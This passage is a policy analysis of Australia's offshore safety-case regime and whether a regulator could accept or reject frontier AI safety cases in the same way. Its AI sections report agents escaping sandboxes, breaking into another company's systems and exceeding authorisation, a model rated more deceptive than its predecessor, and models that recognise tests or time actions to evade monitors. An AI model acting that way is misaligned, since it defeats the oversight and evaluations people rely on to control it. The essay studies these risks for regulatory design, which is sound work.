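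Deloitte found that NOPSEMA was competent, that its assessment procedures were robust, and that its staff had strong skills in safety, wells and the environment. But it concluded that NOPSEMA and the industry weren't getting the full value from safety cases, well plans and environment plans. It recommended a working group in which they could agree on what makes a good submission.

Deloitte also found a more practical problem. NOPSEMA's computer system stored safety cases as PDF or Word files, so staff couldn't easily compare the major accidents described in a case with the incidents that had since happened at the facility. An inspector planning a visit had to read the safety case and the facility's history separately and connect them. Deloitte recommended turning more of the information in safety cases into searchable data, which would also make missed commitments easier to spot.

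### Industry's complaints, and the assessors' reply

Companies told Deloitte that getting a safety case accepted was taking more and more work. They said NOPSEMA kept demanding more proof that risks were ALARP, even when the risk was small. They also said it sometimes asked for information already in the submission, and that its questions depended on the individual assessor's expertise and past experience. Some of these complaints covered all three types of document, so they don't necessarily show how bad the problem was for safety cases.

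NOPSEMA's assessors, by contrast, felt that some operators submitted inadequate work, waited for the regulator to list the gaps, and then fixed only those. They felt that others included every possible detail to be sure of acceptance and didn't concentrate on the most important risks. NOPSEMA also thought that companies might see its push for continuous improvement as constantly rising standards.

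Both accounts are plausible, and each side's behaviour could encourage the other's. If operators can't predict what an assessor will ask, including everything is a sensible precaution. But assessors have more trouble finding answers in a longer document, so they are more likely to ask for something it already contains.

The survey evidence has limitations. About 44 per cent of respondents wrongly thought NOPSEMA was responsible for developing government policy, and only 63 per cent identified assessing submissions against legal criteria as one of its functions. The published percentages suggest that only 57 people answered this question. Still, the complaint about inconsistency is fairly credible, because NOPSEMA itself told Deloitte that its divisions needed to coordinate better. It has since combined its safety and environment teams.

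### The unions' complaints

Unions and worker representatives have been more concerned that NOPSEMA and the companies don't involve workers enough. The 2011 panel called for more contact with the offshore workforce, directly and through its representatives. NOPSA already held an annual forum for health and safety representatives (workers elected to speak for their colleagues on safety) and published a handbook for them.

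Nine years later, Deloitte still encouraged NOPSEMA to look for gaps in its contact with representatives who don't work for the operator. This matters because contractors do much of the work offshore, often moving between facilities. Deloitte also suggested more forums where NOPSEMA, companies and unions could discuss safety.

Some people outside the industry told Deloitte that NOPSEMA prosecuted too rarely. Between 2005 and 2013, NOPSA and NOPSEMA finalised seven briefs for prosecutors, two of which led to successful prosecutions. Deloitte replied that NOPSEMA used many other enforcement measures but didn't publicise them enough. This reasonably answers the charge of inaction, but it doesn't show that the lesser measures were strong enough. Deloitte itself recommended making company officers personally responsible for exercising due diligence, as they are under the general workplace safety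 laws.

The disagreement continues. According to a December 2025 headline on the Energy News Bulletin's *DOF* page, which collects stories about a subsea contractor, NOPSEMA had begun an internal review after complaints about procedure, and unions claimed that recent investigations lacked rigour.

Companies and workers agree that safety cases are too long. Some companies told Deloitte that their safety cases were too cumbersome for workers to use, and that corporate teams wrote the documents to get NOPSEMA's acceptance, then handed them to the people running the facility. A technician who has to search hundreds of pages for the procedure on a faulty valve is unlikely to consult the safety case. Shortening the parts that workers use would help both companies and workers, and the operator could keep the detailed calculations in separate technical volumes.

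### The 2021 safety review and the 2025 survey

The federal resources department reviewed the offshore safety rules while Deloitte was reviewing the regulator. It ran an online survey from November 2019 to January 2020. According to the Department of Industry, Science, Energy and Resources' *Offshore safety review draft policy framework*, most submissions supported keeping a system in which the law sets the objectives and companies choose how to meet them. Workers particularly wanted better management of fatigue.

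The union federation ACTU (2020) wanted the offshore rules to match Australia's general workplace safety laws more closely. It argued that the government's plan to have NOPSEMA regulate offshore wind farms strengthened the case for consistent rules.

The Department of Industry, Science, Energy and Resources set out its proposed changes in the *Offshore oil and gas safety review policy framework* (2021). Parliament amended the Act in May 2024, and the new Safety Regulations took effect more than five years after the survey. Workers gained better-trained representatives and protections against bullying, but the separate offshore safety regime remained.

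In 2025 NOPSEMA commissioned its own survey. According to NOPSEMA's summary, the consultants invited 90 organisations, 50 people registered, and 34 completed the survey, so at least 56 of the organisations did not complete it. The participants included NOPSEMA's own Advisory Board, as well as conservation groups and fishing bodies, which may know little about safety cases.

NOPSEMA concluded that stakeholders still saw it as effective, capable and independent. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because with 34 respondents one changed answer moves a result by about three percentage points, and people who distrust the regulator may have been less willing to take part.

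### Fewer leaks and one death

Accident records are a better guide than surveys to whether the work has become safer. NOPSEMA's industry report for 2025 records one death in the ten years from 2016. Two workers died on the drilling rig *Stena Clyde* on a single day in August 2012. There were no deaths in 2025, and injury rates were close to their lowest in five years, according to NOPSEMA (2026).

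Leaks are more relevant than injuries to the purpose of a safety case, because explosions often start with a leak. Uncontrolled gas and oil releases of between 1 and 300 kilograms fell from 16 in 2016 to 8 in 2025, while the hours people worked offshore rose from 9.9 million to 14.6 million. The rate therefore fell by roughly two-thirds, from about 1.6 leaks per million hours to about 0.5.

That probably exaggerates the improvement. Drilling crews and construction ships add many working hours but little of the production equipment that leaks, and 2025 was a busy year for drilling. The numbers of platforms and floating production vessels hardly changed between 2018 and 2025, so the fall from 16 leaks to 8 is a fairer measure.

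Even that could partly be luck, because if leaks were equally likely in both years, there would still be about an 8 per cent chance of at least 16 of the 24 happening in 2016. The figures for the years in between would show whether there was a steady decline or just a bad year followed by a good one. The count also excludes leaks above 300 kilograms, which NOPSEMA records separately and could be much more dangerous.

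Other measures are mixed. OE Digital's *NOPSEMA Releases Australia's Offshore Energy Industry Performance Report* quotes chief executive Sue McCarrey as saying that well integrity incidents fell substantially in 2025. Environmental incidents fell from their 2024 peak but were still higher than in earlier years.

Injury figures can also miss the events that safety cases exist to prevent. NOPSEMA's *Annual Offshore Performance Report to 31 December 2020* (2021) counted 27 injuries and 368 dangerous occurrences that year. Montara, the country's worst offshore blowout, killed nobody, so it would not appear in a count of deaths. Likewise, a company could lower its injury count every year by reducing falls on stairs, even while its shut-down valves were getting slower.

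### How does Australia compare with other countries?

Australia compares less well on lost-time injuries (those that keep someone off work). Its rate has been persistently higher than other countries' rates, which is at least consistent with the 2011 panel's view that Australia lagged the world's best.

But lost-time injury rates depend on what companies do after an injury as well as on how many people get hurt. A sprained wrist may count as a lost-time injury if the company flies the worker home from a remote facility, but not if it finds the worker a desk job for a few days.

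Comparing only major injuries reduces this problem, because someone with an injury such as a broken leg can rarely return to work the next day, even at a desk. But Australia's industry is small. NOPSEMA recorded one serious injury in 8.5 million hours of work in 2020, so a second would have doubled the annual rate. An average over many years would be more reliable, if each country defined a major injury the same way.

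Neither measure compares the risk of a disaster. A country could have more sprained wrists than Norway and still be better at preventing explosions.

### Why the figures can't show that safety cases prevent disasters

Disasters are so rare that even a dangerous industry can go ten years without one. The table shows how likely that is at different underlying rates, assuming disasters are independent and the risk stays constant.

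| Average time between disasters in the whole industry | Chance of none in ten years |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 14% |
| 10 years | 37% |
| 20 years | 61% |
| 50 years | 82% |

Suppose NOPSEMA's assessments halved the risk, from an average of one disaster every 10 years to one every 20. The chance of a decade without a disaster would rise only from 37 to 61 per cent, so nobody could tell from one such decade which rate was the true one.

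Smaller incidents are frequent enough to count, but changes in the reporting rules make some of them difficult to compare over time. The current scheme for reporting well integrity incidents has applied to titleholders only since January 2016, so there are no matching figures for earlier years. Operators must also now report damage to any control they have listed as critical, so an operator that lists more controls may report more incidents without being less safe.

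Every facility in Commonwealth waters has needed a safety case since the late 1990s, so there are no similar Australian facilities without one to compare them with. Better equipment, different companies and stricter inspections could each have reduced leaks over the same period. Deloitte found that NOPSEMA had contributed positively to safety but said its precise effect was hard to measure.

NOPSEMA could still learn more from its existing records. For example, it could check whether a facility has fewer leaks in the two years after a five-yearly revision of its safety case than in the two years before. Comparing each facility with itself would avoid confusing the effect of a good safety case with that of a good operator. It would not separate the effect of the revision from other changes, but it would be a better test than a national total. The auditors in 2014 and Deloitte in 2020 both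 criticised NOPSEMA for measuring mostly its own activity, such as the number of inspections completed, rather than results.

### Does Australia meet Hopkins's conditions?

Since the accident figures can't settle the matter, another approach is to ask whether the regime has the features it would need to be effective. Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial disasters, has identified five of these features.

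| Hopkins's condition | Australian evidence |
|---|---|
| Companies must manage hazards systematically | The Regulations require it, but some companies treat the document as a formality |
| Companies must make their case to a regulator | They must, and about one assessment in six falls short of acceptance |
| The regulator is competent and independent | Reviewers have consistently found it competent, though it depends on the minister for its levy rates |
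| Workers take part | The law requires it, but long documents and gaps in contact with contractors' representatives make it harder |
| Companies have a general duty to keep people safe | They do, and acceptance of a safety case doesn't reduce it |

Montara shows why a regulator's competence matters, because the official who approved the well plan was not able to assess it. NOPSEMA is much stronger than that regulator. It has specialists and written procedures, and outside reviewers have checked its work.

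Worker participation is probably the condition Australia meets least well. If a corporate team writes the safety case and crews find it too long to read, fewer people will notice the mistakes that assessors can't see from the document. NOPSEMA could test this with little effort by having inspectors ask a few workers which major accidents could happen where they work and which controls protect them. If the workers can't answer, the consultation records in the safety case are weak evidence that workers meaningfully took part.

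### Do safety cases encourage wishful thinking?

Nancy Leveson, an American engineer who specialises in system safety, has criticised safety cases on more basic grounds. She argues that they invite confirmation bias, because an engineer whose job is to show that a platform is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She would have engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe.

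Defenders of the Australian system can answer that it already requires this, because the formal safety assessment must cover every hazard that could cause a major accident, and NOPSEMA's assessors then challenge the assessment.

But the company that identifies the hazards also wants permission to operate, and it may stop looking once it has enough to satisfy NOPSEMA. Assessors have complained that some operators wait to be told about their own weaknesses, which is close to what we would expect from Leveson's argument. Assessors are less likely to share the operator's bias, but they start from its safety case, which can draw their attention away from hazards it omits.

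The facility failures since 2019 partly support her argument. Prelude supports it most, because inspectors found the power system poorly understood even after an earlier total failure. The *Northern Endeavour* and the *Montara Venture* support it less, since missed repairs and inspections have more to do with money and management than with biased analysis.

NOPSEMA could reduce the risk of confirmation bias without abandoning safety cases. For the two or three worst accidents that could happen at each facility, the operator could have engineers who did not write the safety case look for ways its controls might fail. The operator would then submit their findings and its response to each. On Prelude, such a team might have asked what would happen if the emergency generators failed too.

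## Could a regulator accept or reject safety cases for frontier AI in the same way?

A regulator could probably apply NOPSEMA's procedure to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), but it would have much weaker grounds for its decisions. Engineers have decades of records on how pipes leak and valves stick, but nobody has comparable knowledge of a new AI model, which its developer may replace within months. As of early December 2026, no jurisdiction seems to make a developer wait for a public body to accept its safety case.

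### Who has proposed it

*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) set out an early version of the proposal. It recommended that regulators read each safety case alongside a "risk case", in which independent experts argue that the system is dangerous, so that regulators hear both sides, as in a trial. It also recommended that regulators revoke a certificate immediately if new evidence undermines the safety case. NOPSEMA has no equivalent of the risk case, and it must give 30 days' notice before withdrawing an acceptance.

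*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes what a developer might write. The simplest argument is that the model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe even if it tries. The developer lists dangerous tasks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and tests whether the model can do them. Once a model can, the developer has to argue that its safeguards work or that the model won't use its abilities to cause catastrophic harm, both of which are harder to show. The simplest argument is no longer much use for hacking risks, because in July 2026 AI agents from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of another technology company, Hugging Face.

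Few writers on AI mention offshore regulation. Buhl and colleagues list offshore installations among the industries where a regulator must approve a safety case in advance, but they cite British law. Lee, Zhu and colleagues, most of whom work at Australia's national science agency, cite NOPSEMA only in passing in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), on keeping a safety case up to date. No author seems to have compared NOPSEMA's acceptance decisions with AI regulation in any detail. Nuclear power is a more common model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of articles that use this model, describes those on domestic safety regulation as quite optimistic that AI regulators can adapt proven frameworks.

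Developers have started to adopt the idea. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and again before public release. But the reviewers are OpenAI's own, with possible oversight from a committee of its foundation's board, so the company acts as both operator and regulator.

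### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union has the strongest powers. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the European Commission can evaluate a model and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. But developers don't need the Commission's acceptance to release a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses risks to comply with both the EU law and California's frontier AI law, mainly for models it has already released.

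California's law makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties, and Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315. None of the three appears to require the state to accept a safety case before a model is released. A separate California bill, SB 813, proposed voluntary certification by private bodies, which would give certified developers some protection from lawsuits. Britain has no frontier AI statute. *Safety Cases*, by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues at the government's AI Security Institute, argues for safety cases, but the institute can't block a model.

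The main bill in the US Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which would replace all three state laws (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains that the government would license independent organisations to assess developers, and the commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill's sponsor hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined bill in December. At the end of November, Stanton (2026) described US legislation as largely stalled in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, though that could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January.

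Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has circulated a narrower draft. According to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over US$1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control, and a federal judge would have to agree.

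These bills put the burden of proof on the government, whereas the Australian regime puts it on the operator. An operator can't start while NOPSEMA has doubts about its safety case. Under either bill, a developer can carry on despite the government's doubts about a model until officials can show that a disaster is close.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further, outlining five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to InfoCom's Greek report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), public agencies or licensed third parties would carry out compulsory tests, and the government could block the training or use of a model whose capabilities had passed a threshold without matching improvements in safeguards. That is closer to acceptance, but under a power to block, a developer might still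 be able to go ahead if officials did nothing. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

### Could a public body hire enough experts?

NOPSEMA has recruited specialists from the industry it regulates, although only about 90 per cent of its posts were filled in mid-2025. An AI regulator would find it harder to recruit such specialists. Buhl and colleagues expect expertise to stay mostly inside the AI companies, and they think some of what developers know would be difficult to pass on even if the law required it.

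The regulator would also have fewer cases to assess. NOPSEMA receives more than 100 safety cases a year, whereas the FRONTIER Act covers only a "handful" of companies, according to a sponsor quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that an earlier draft would have authorised US$100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models. If an expert costs US$500,000 a year, which is a guess, US$50 million would pay for 100 experts and leave the same amount for computing and everything else. So money is probably not the main obstacle. Keeping the experts would be difficult, because the companies they assessed would be their most likely next employers.

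In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI plan, raises a different objection, that the risks of a general-purpose technology are too varied for one licensing body. This is a good argument against making one regulator responsible for every harm AI could do, but a safety case doesn't have to cover every harm. NOPSEMA's formal safety assessment leaves out oil spills that endanger nobody, and an AI safety case could cover only the three dangers in Anthropic's draft. The regulator would still need biologists, security engineers and machine learning researchers, a wider mix of expertise than a platform requires.

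The rival approach is to leave most of the work to private companies. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for it, wants licensed verifiers to compete and the government to revoke the licence of any whose work proves unreliable in practice. Australia's independent validators are private too, but NOPSEMA makes the decision itself. That matters because a verifier that wants to be hired again has a reason to please its customers, even if its fee is the same whatever it finds. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes that the Anthropic draft would let laboratories pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

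### Could it judge the arguments without detailed standards?

NOPSEMA's assessors decide whether a goal-based argument is good enough, but they have many engineering standards to help them. The engineer who approved the Montara well had little more than the phrase "good oilfield practice" to judge it by.

An AI regulator would start closer to his position. Lee and colleagues point out that two teams may mean substantially different things by a "robustness claim". Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of systems with much more dangerous capabilities. Specialists from older safety fields are also dissatisfied. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan find limitations in the way AI alignment researchers build safety cases and propose rethinking it using established methods. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), from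 the University of York, calls for a case that covers the whole system in which a model operates.

The lack of an accident record makes this worse. As an illustration, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a chance of one in 10 million or more per year that a system causes an event killing at least 1,000 people. If a type of system has run for N years without such an event, we can be 95 per cent confident that the annual rate is below about 3/N. Showing that the rate was below one in 10 million would therefore take some 30 million years of operation, or 30,000 years each for a thousand identical systems.

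Offshore operators can't establish the rate of rare disasters this way either, so they estimate it from smaller events. They know roughly how often a joint leaks and how often leaking gas ignites. An AI developer could try the same. Suppose a model attempts something dangerous in one of every 10,000 tasks, and an automatic monitor misses one attempt in 100. Multiplying the two gives one undetected attempt per million tasks.

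But that calculation works only if the two failures are independent. A capable model might choose to act when the monitor was least likely to notice, and the monitor could then miss most of the attempts that mattered. A gas leak doesn't adapt to avoid detectors. Safety engineers mostly deal with systems that are dangerous because they are complicated, and have less experience with systems that may actively work around the controls.

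Smaller incidents could still provide useful evidence. Just as offshore operators must report small gas leaks, a regulator could require developers to report every time a model gets out of its sandbox, the closed computer environment meant to contain it. Baker Botts notes that incident reports from leading laboratories so far show no damage above US$1 billion and no widespread deaths. That is somewhat reassuring about today's models, but it is much weaker evidence about the next one, which may be able to do things that its predecessors couldn't.

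A regulator would also find it hard to apply the ALARP test, which weighs the cost of each further measure against the risk. For a frontier developer, the next measure is often another month of testing. The company can estimate the revenue it would lose, but without a reasonable estimate of the risk, neither it nor the regulator can judge whether the cost is disproportionate.

A regulator could compensate by setting some minimum rules, as Borthwick recommended for wells when he called for two tested barriers. Some could come from OpenAI's guidelines, which include tamper-proof records of what agents do and a live monitor that can pause a training run automatically, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI also now believes frontier models should have no live internet access during training. An inspector could check all of these without settling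 any deep questions about AI. More standards may follow, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up an industry standards body by early 2027, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The regulator would then have to judge whether the standards the companies set themselves were adequate.

### Would the information be true?

NOPSEMA mostly takes an operator's facts on trust until it inspects the facility. An AI regulator could check more before it decided. It could rerun the developer's tests on an identical copy of the model, while NOPSEMA has no identical copy of a gas platform to test. It could also use embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with nearly the same access as employees. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with some. They might notice if managers had left a concern raised by staff out of the safety case, which a NOPSEMA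 assessor reading documents in Perth would probably miss.

A developer can report its tests honestly and still be wrong, because the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024) discusses systems that hide their true capabilities and objectives while pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should track how often models recognise that they are being tested and set limits above which training can't continue.

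A model that recognises even some of its tests could badly distort the results. Suppose a model would break a serious rule in one of every 1,000 ordinary tasks, and evaluators give it 3,000 test tasks. They should see about three violations, and the chance of seeing none is only 5 per cent. Now suppose the model recognises 90 per cent of the tests and behaves perfectly in those. The evaluators should expect 0.3 violations, and the chance of seeing none rises to 74 per cent. They would need 30,000 tasks to bring that chance back down to 5 per cent, and if the model recognised every test, adding more would not help.

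The regulator would therefore need evidence from outside the tests, such as records of how the model behaves in real use. Developers can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they act. According to OpenAI, for example, a model that states its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. A safety case that relied on this reasoning would need to treat it as a critical control, and the developer would have to show that training wasn't teaching the model to hide it.

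### Ninety days against seven weeks

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests, leading models have held first place for a median of about seven weeks. NOPSEMA has 90 days to assess a new safety case, about 1.8 times that median. Two full attempts under the Australian rules can take 360 days, long enough for the leading model to change about seven times.

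If OpenAI had submitted a safety case for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the day it began releasing the model, NOPSEMA's deadline would have been 2 December. By then OpenAI had planned and cancelled a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026).

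But the comparison overstates the problem, because the seven weeks measure how fast competitors overtake one another. If only one developer had to wait 90 days, its model would often be out of date before anyone could buy it, but if every developer had to wait, their ranking would change much less. A fixed wait also need not reduce the number of new models each year, as long as the regulator can assess several at once.

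Copying NOPSEMA's rule against assessing two submissions for the same safety case at once would create a bottleneck. A developer that submitted a new model every seven weeks would send in about seven a year, but a regulator that took 90 days to assess each one could decide on only four. With the 30-day limit for revisions, it could keep up. Whether the regulator could keep pace therefore depends largely on whether a new model counts as a new case or as a revision of an old one.

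Some developers already propose comparable delays. Amodei wants a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help build its successors, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). A regulator could use that time for its assessment. Anthropic plans to try a wait of only 14 days, InfoCom reports, but it has also put off training its next model by at least six weeks. In Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage of its own pause in September as a reason for common standards. A compulsory wait would reduce that disadvantage by delaying every developer under the same law. It wouldn't bind Chinese developers, which is why Amodei pairs his proposals with tighter controls on chip exports to China.

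The 90-day deadline could also be too short for an AI regulator. It is already tight for a floating gas plant, and assessors understand steel and methane much better than they understand how a new model reasons. An AI regulator would probably have to propose a new timetable quite often, as NOPSEMA is allowed to.

### Which step would need acceptance?

A regulator could require a developer to have its safety case accepted before it trains a model, before its staff use the model, or before the public can use it. The developer would know different things at each point.

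| Event | What the developer could argue by then | Closest offshore step |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | The sandbox will contain the model, and staff will notice if it tries to get out | Design notification |
| Internal use | Test results show what the model can do, and staff have limited its tools | Acceptance for installation |
| Public release | Internal use has gone well, and the defences against misuse work | Acceptance for operation |

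Requiring an accepted safety case only before public release, the point most people think of first, would miss some of the recent incidents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were ones that OpenAI was testing, and in September another OpenAI agent used a gap in the company's internet restrictions to query a public chatbot. None of these agents was serving a customer. Offshore operators can build a platform in a shipyard without an accepted safety case, which is reasonable because a half-built platform contains no gas, but a half-trained model can already act.

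The model itself is hardest to judge at the training stage. Lee and colleagues stress that developers discover a model's capabilities after training, so a safety case written beforehand can't describe them with much confidence. It can describe the sandbox, the monitoring and the people who can stop the run. It would be a narrower case about containment, which the regulator could test by trying to break out of the sandbox. NOPSEMA only comments on offshore designs at the equivalent stage, but an AI regulator would need the power to reject the case, because the danger can begin before the model is finished.

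OpenAI has proposed checks at more than one of these points and already reviews its models at each transition. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei's plan includes compulsory risk assessments before training and internal use. A staged safety case would fit this approach well and would give the regulator three decisions to make about each model.

An AI regulator would need much stronger evidence before accepting the public release of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Anyone with a copy could run and change the model, and the developer couldn't recall it. The model would stay in use even if the regulator withdrew its acceptance. NOPSEMA may register an operator only if that operator has day-to-day control of the facility, and nobody would have that control over a model with public weights.

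### What would count as a revision?

An AI model is in one respect more stable than an offshore platform, because its weights don't corrode and a developer can prove that a copy is identical to the one it tested. But the conditions it operates in change, including the tools it can use and the instructions people give it. Most of the reasons for revising an offshore safety case have a plausible equivalent in AI.

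| Offshore reason for a revision | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|
| The operator plans a modification that the case doesn't cover | Further training gives the model abilities that the developer hasn't tested |
| Several planned modifications together change the risk significantly | A year of small updates and better tools adds up to a more capable system |
| The activities change | The developer gives the model live internet access |
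| The facility loses a critical control | Users find a reliable way around the misuse filters |
| The technical knowledge behind the case becomes outdated | Researchers show that models recognise a test the case relied on |

The developer would have to decide which changes were significant, and offshore operators sometimes get this wrong. A numerical trigger would help. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that allows for a year of improvements in how people prompt and equip the model, and for further training that uses up to 10 per cent of the computing power of the original training. The developer needs a new case beyond either limit. But a small amount of well-chosen training could add a dangerous ability while staying far below the 10 per cent limit.

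*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers instead of particular models, which would avoid part of this problem. It argues that models change so quickly that any rule based on a model's characteristics may soon be out of date. The offshore system already combines both approaches, because a safety case describes the company's safety management system as well as the facility. An AI developer's safety case could likewise have one long-lasting section on the company's security, monitoring and chain of command, and a shorter section for each model. The regulator would reassess the company section only when the developer changed it, which would make a 30-day decision on a new model more realistic.

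This would work less well for companies that build products on someone else's model. Lee and colleagues note that the supplier may update the model, and that the product's owner can't control these updates. The original developer would therefore have to be mainly responsible for getting the safety case accepted.

### Could it refuse a powerful company?

NOPSEMA kept Shell's Prelude shut for about three months, and about 17 per cent of its completed assessments end without an acceptance. In AI, US export controls led Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models on 12 June 2026, according to The News International. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access returned the next day. This shows that a state can act quickly against a large AI company, but because the restrictions came from export law, they are weak evidence that a safety regulator could refuse a model after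 assessing its safety case.

The politics would be difficult. WLRN reports that President Trump has called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and dismissed the industry's own calls for regulation. The FRONTIER Act would give the power to suspend development to the commerce secretary, a member of the president's cabinet whose department exists largely to promote American business. Borthwick warned about this conflict of interest after Montara. In Australia, the minister can't direct NOPSEMA's decision on a safety case.

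Ball also worries that an anti-AI campaign could push a licensing body to refuse models that are safe enough, and he thinks such a body would have too much power over a fundamental technology. NOPSEMA must accept a safety case that meets its legal criteria, which gives operators some protection against unjustified refusals. Similar criteria would protect an AI developer less, because as long as experts disagree about what a good AI safety case looks like, an official who wanted to refuse one could always find a defensible reason.

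Requiring a judge's order, as Anthropic's draft does, would make a politically motivated refusal harder. It would also make a court decide the kind of technical question that Australian courts leave to NOPSEMA. A better compromise might be to let the regulator decide and give the developer a quick appeal to a panel of independent experts. Australian operators have no such appeal.

A refusal would often cost an AI developer less than it costs an offshore operator, because the developer could keep selling its previous model, while a company that can't start up a new gas plant earns nothing from it. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went beyond what users had authorised. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale. OpenAI made that decision itself, though, and might have fought the same decision from a regulator.

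### Who would pay?

NOPSEMA's levies work partly because it has many payers. The annual levy on one floating production vessel covers about 1 per cent of NOPSEMA's spending. If five AI developers split the cost of a US$100 million regulator equally, each would pay US$20 million, or 20 per cent of the total. The developers could afford this. Anthropic's framework would cover developers of very large models that earn more than US$500 million a year from AI or spend more than US$1 billion a year on AI research. Even a company that only just met the revenue test would pay 4 per cent of its AI revenue.

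The regulator's dependence on each company is the bigger problem. If one of the five failed or merged with another, the regulator could lose a fifth of its budget. It could lose as much by rejecting a single safety case if the levy were due only after acceptance, as it is for Australian facilities. The government could fix this by charging for each submission whatever the result, or by funding the regulator from general taxation and recovering the money later.

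AI developers could also threaten to train their models abroad, whereas Shell can't move a gas field to another country. A regulator in a large market could respond as the EU does, by applying its rules to any model on sale there. Those rules wouldn't cover a model that the developer trained and used only in another country.

### The case for and the case against

The best argument for acceptance is that the decision is currently made by the company that profits from approval. OpenAI writes safety cases and reviews them itself. A public body with the final decision would have no financial stake in the company and could refuse. The developer would also have to explain why a model is safe before anyone could use it. Under the American bills, officials would instead look for an imminent disaster, which a fast-moving model might cause before they could prove it was imminent. Even assessors with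 limited knowledge could find contradictions, missing controls and promises that the company hadn't kept. Acceptance wouldn't have to protect the developer in court. Amodei proposes that companies remain liable for harm even when they comply with the new rules, much as Australian operators keep their general safety duty.

The best argument against accepting AI safety cases this way is that acceptance could make people feel safer without making them safer. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that critics have said this about safety cases in other industries. The objection is stronger for AI, because a regulator might approve a long and persuasive document whose central claim nobody knows how to test. Ministers and customers would then trust the model more than they should. Some critics reject the whole approach for the most advanced systems. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants a permanent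 ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, whereas a procedure for accepting such systems assumes that a developer could one day make an adequate case for one.

Both arguments are right about different parts of a safety case. Outsiders can already test whether a sandbox holds, whether a monitor stops a run and whether thieves could steal the weights, but they can't yet test nearly as well whether a model would behave safely when it believed nobody was watching. A regulator could therefore start by accepting or rejecting cases for containment and security, with minimum rules that no argument could override. For the model's own intentions, it could require the developer to submit its evidence and let outside experts challenge it. The regulator would have to state plainly that it had accepted the containment and not the model. Buhl and colleagues suggest a similar first step, in which developers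 submit safety cases before the regulator has any power to refuse them, so that its staff can learn how to judge them. But developers would be releasing new models every few weeks while the staff learned, so the law should set a date for the power to refuse to begin.
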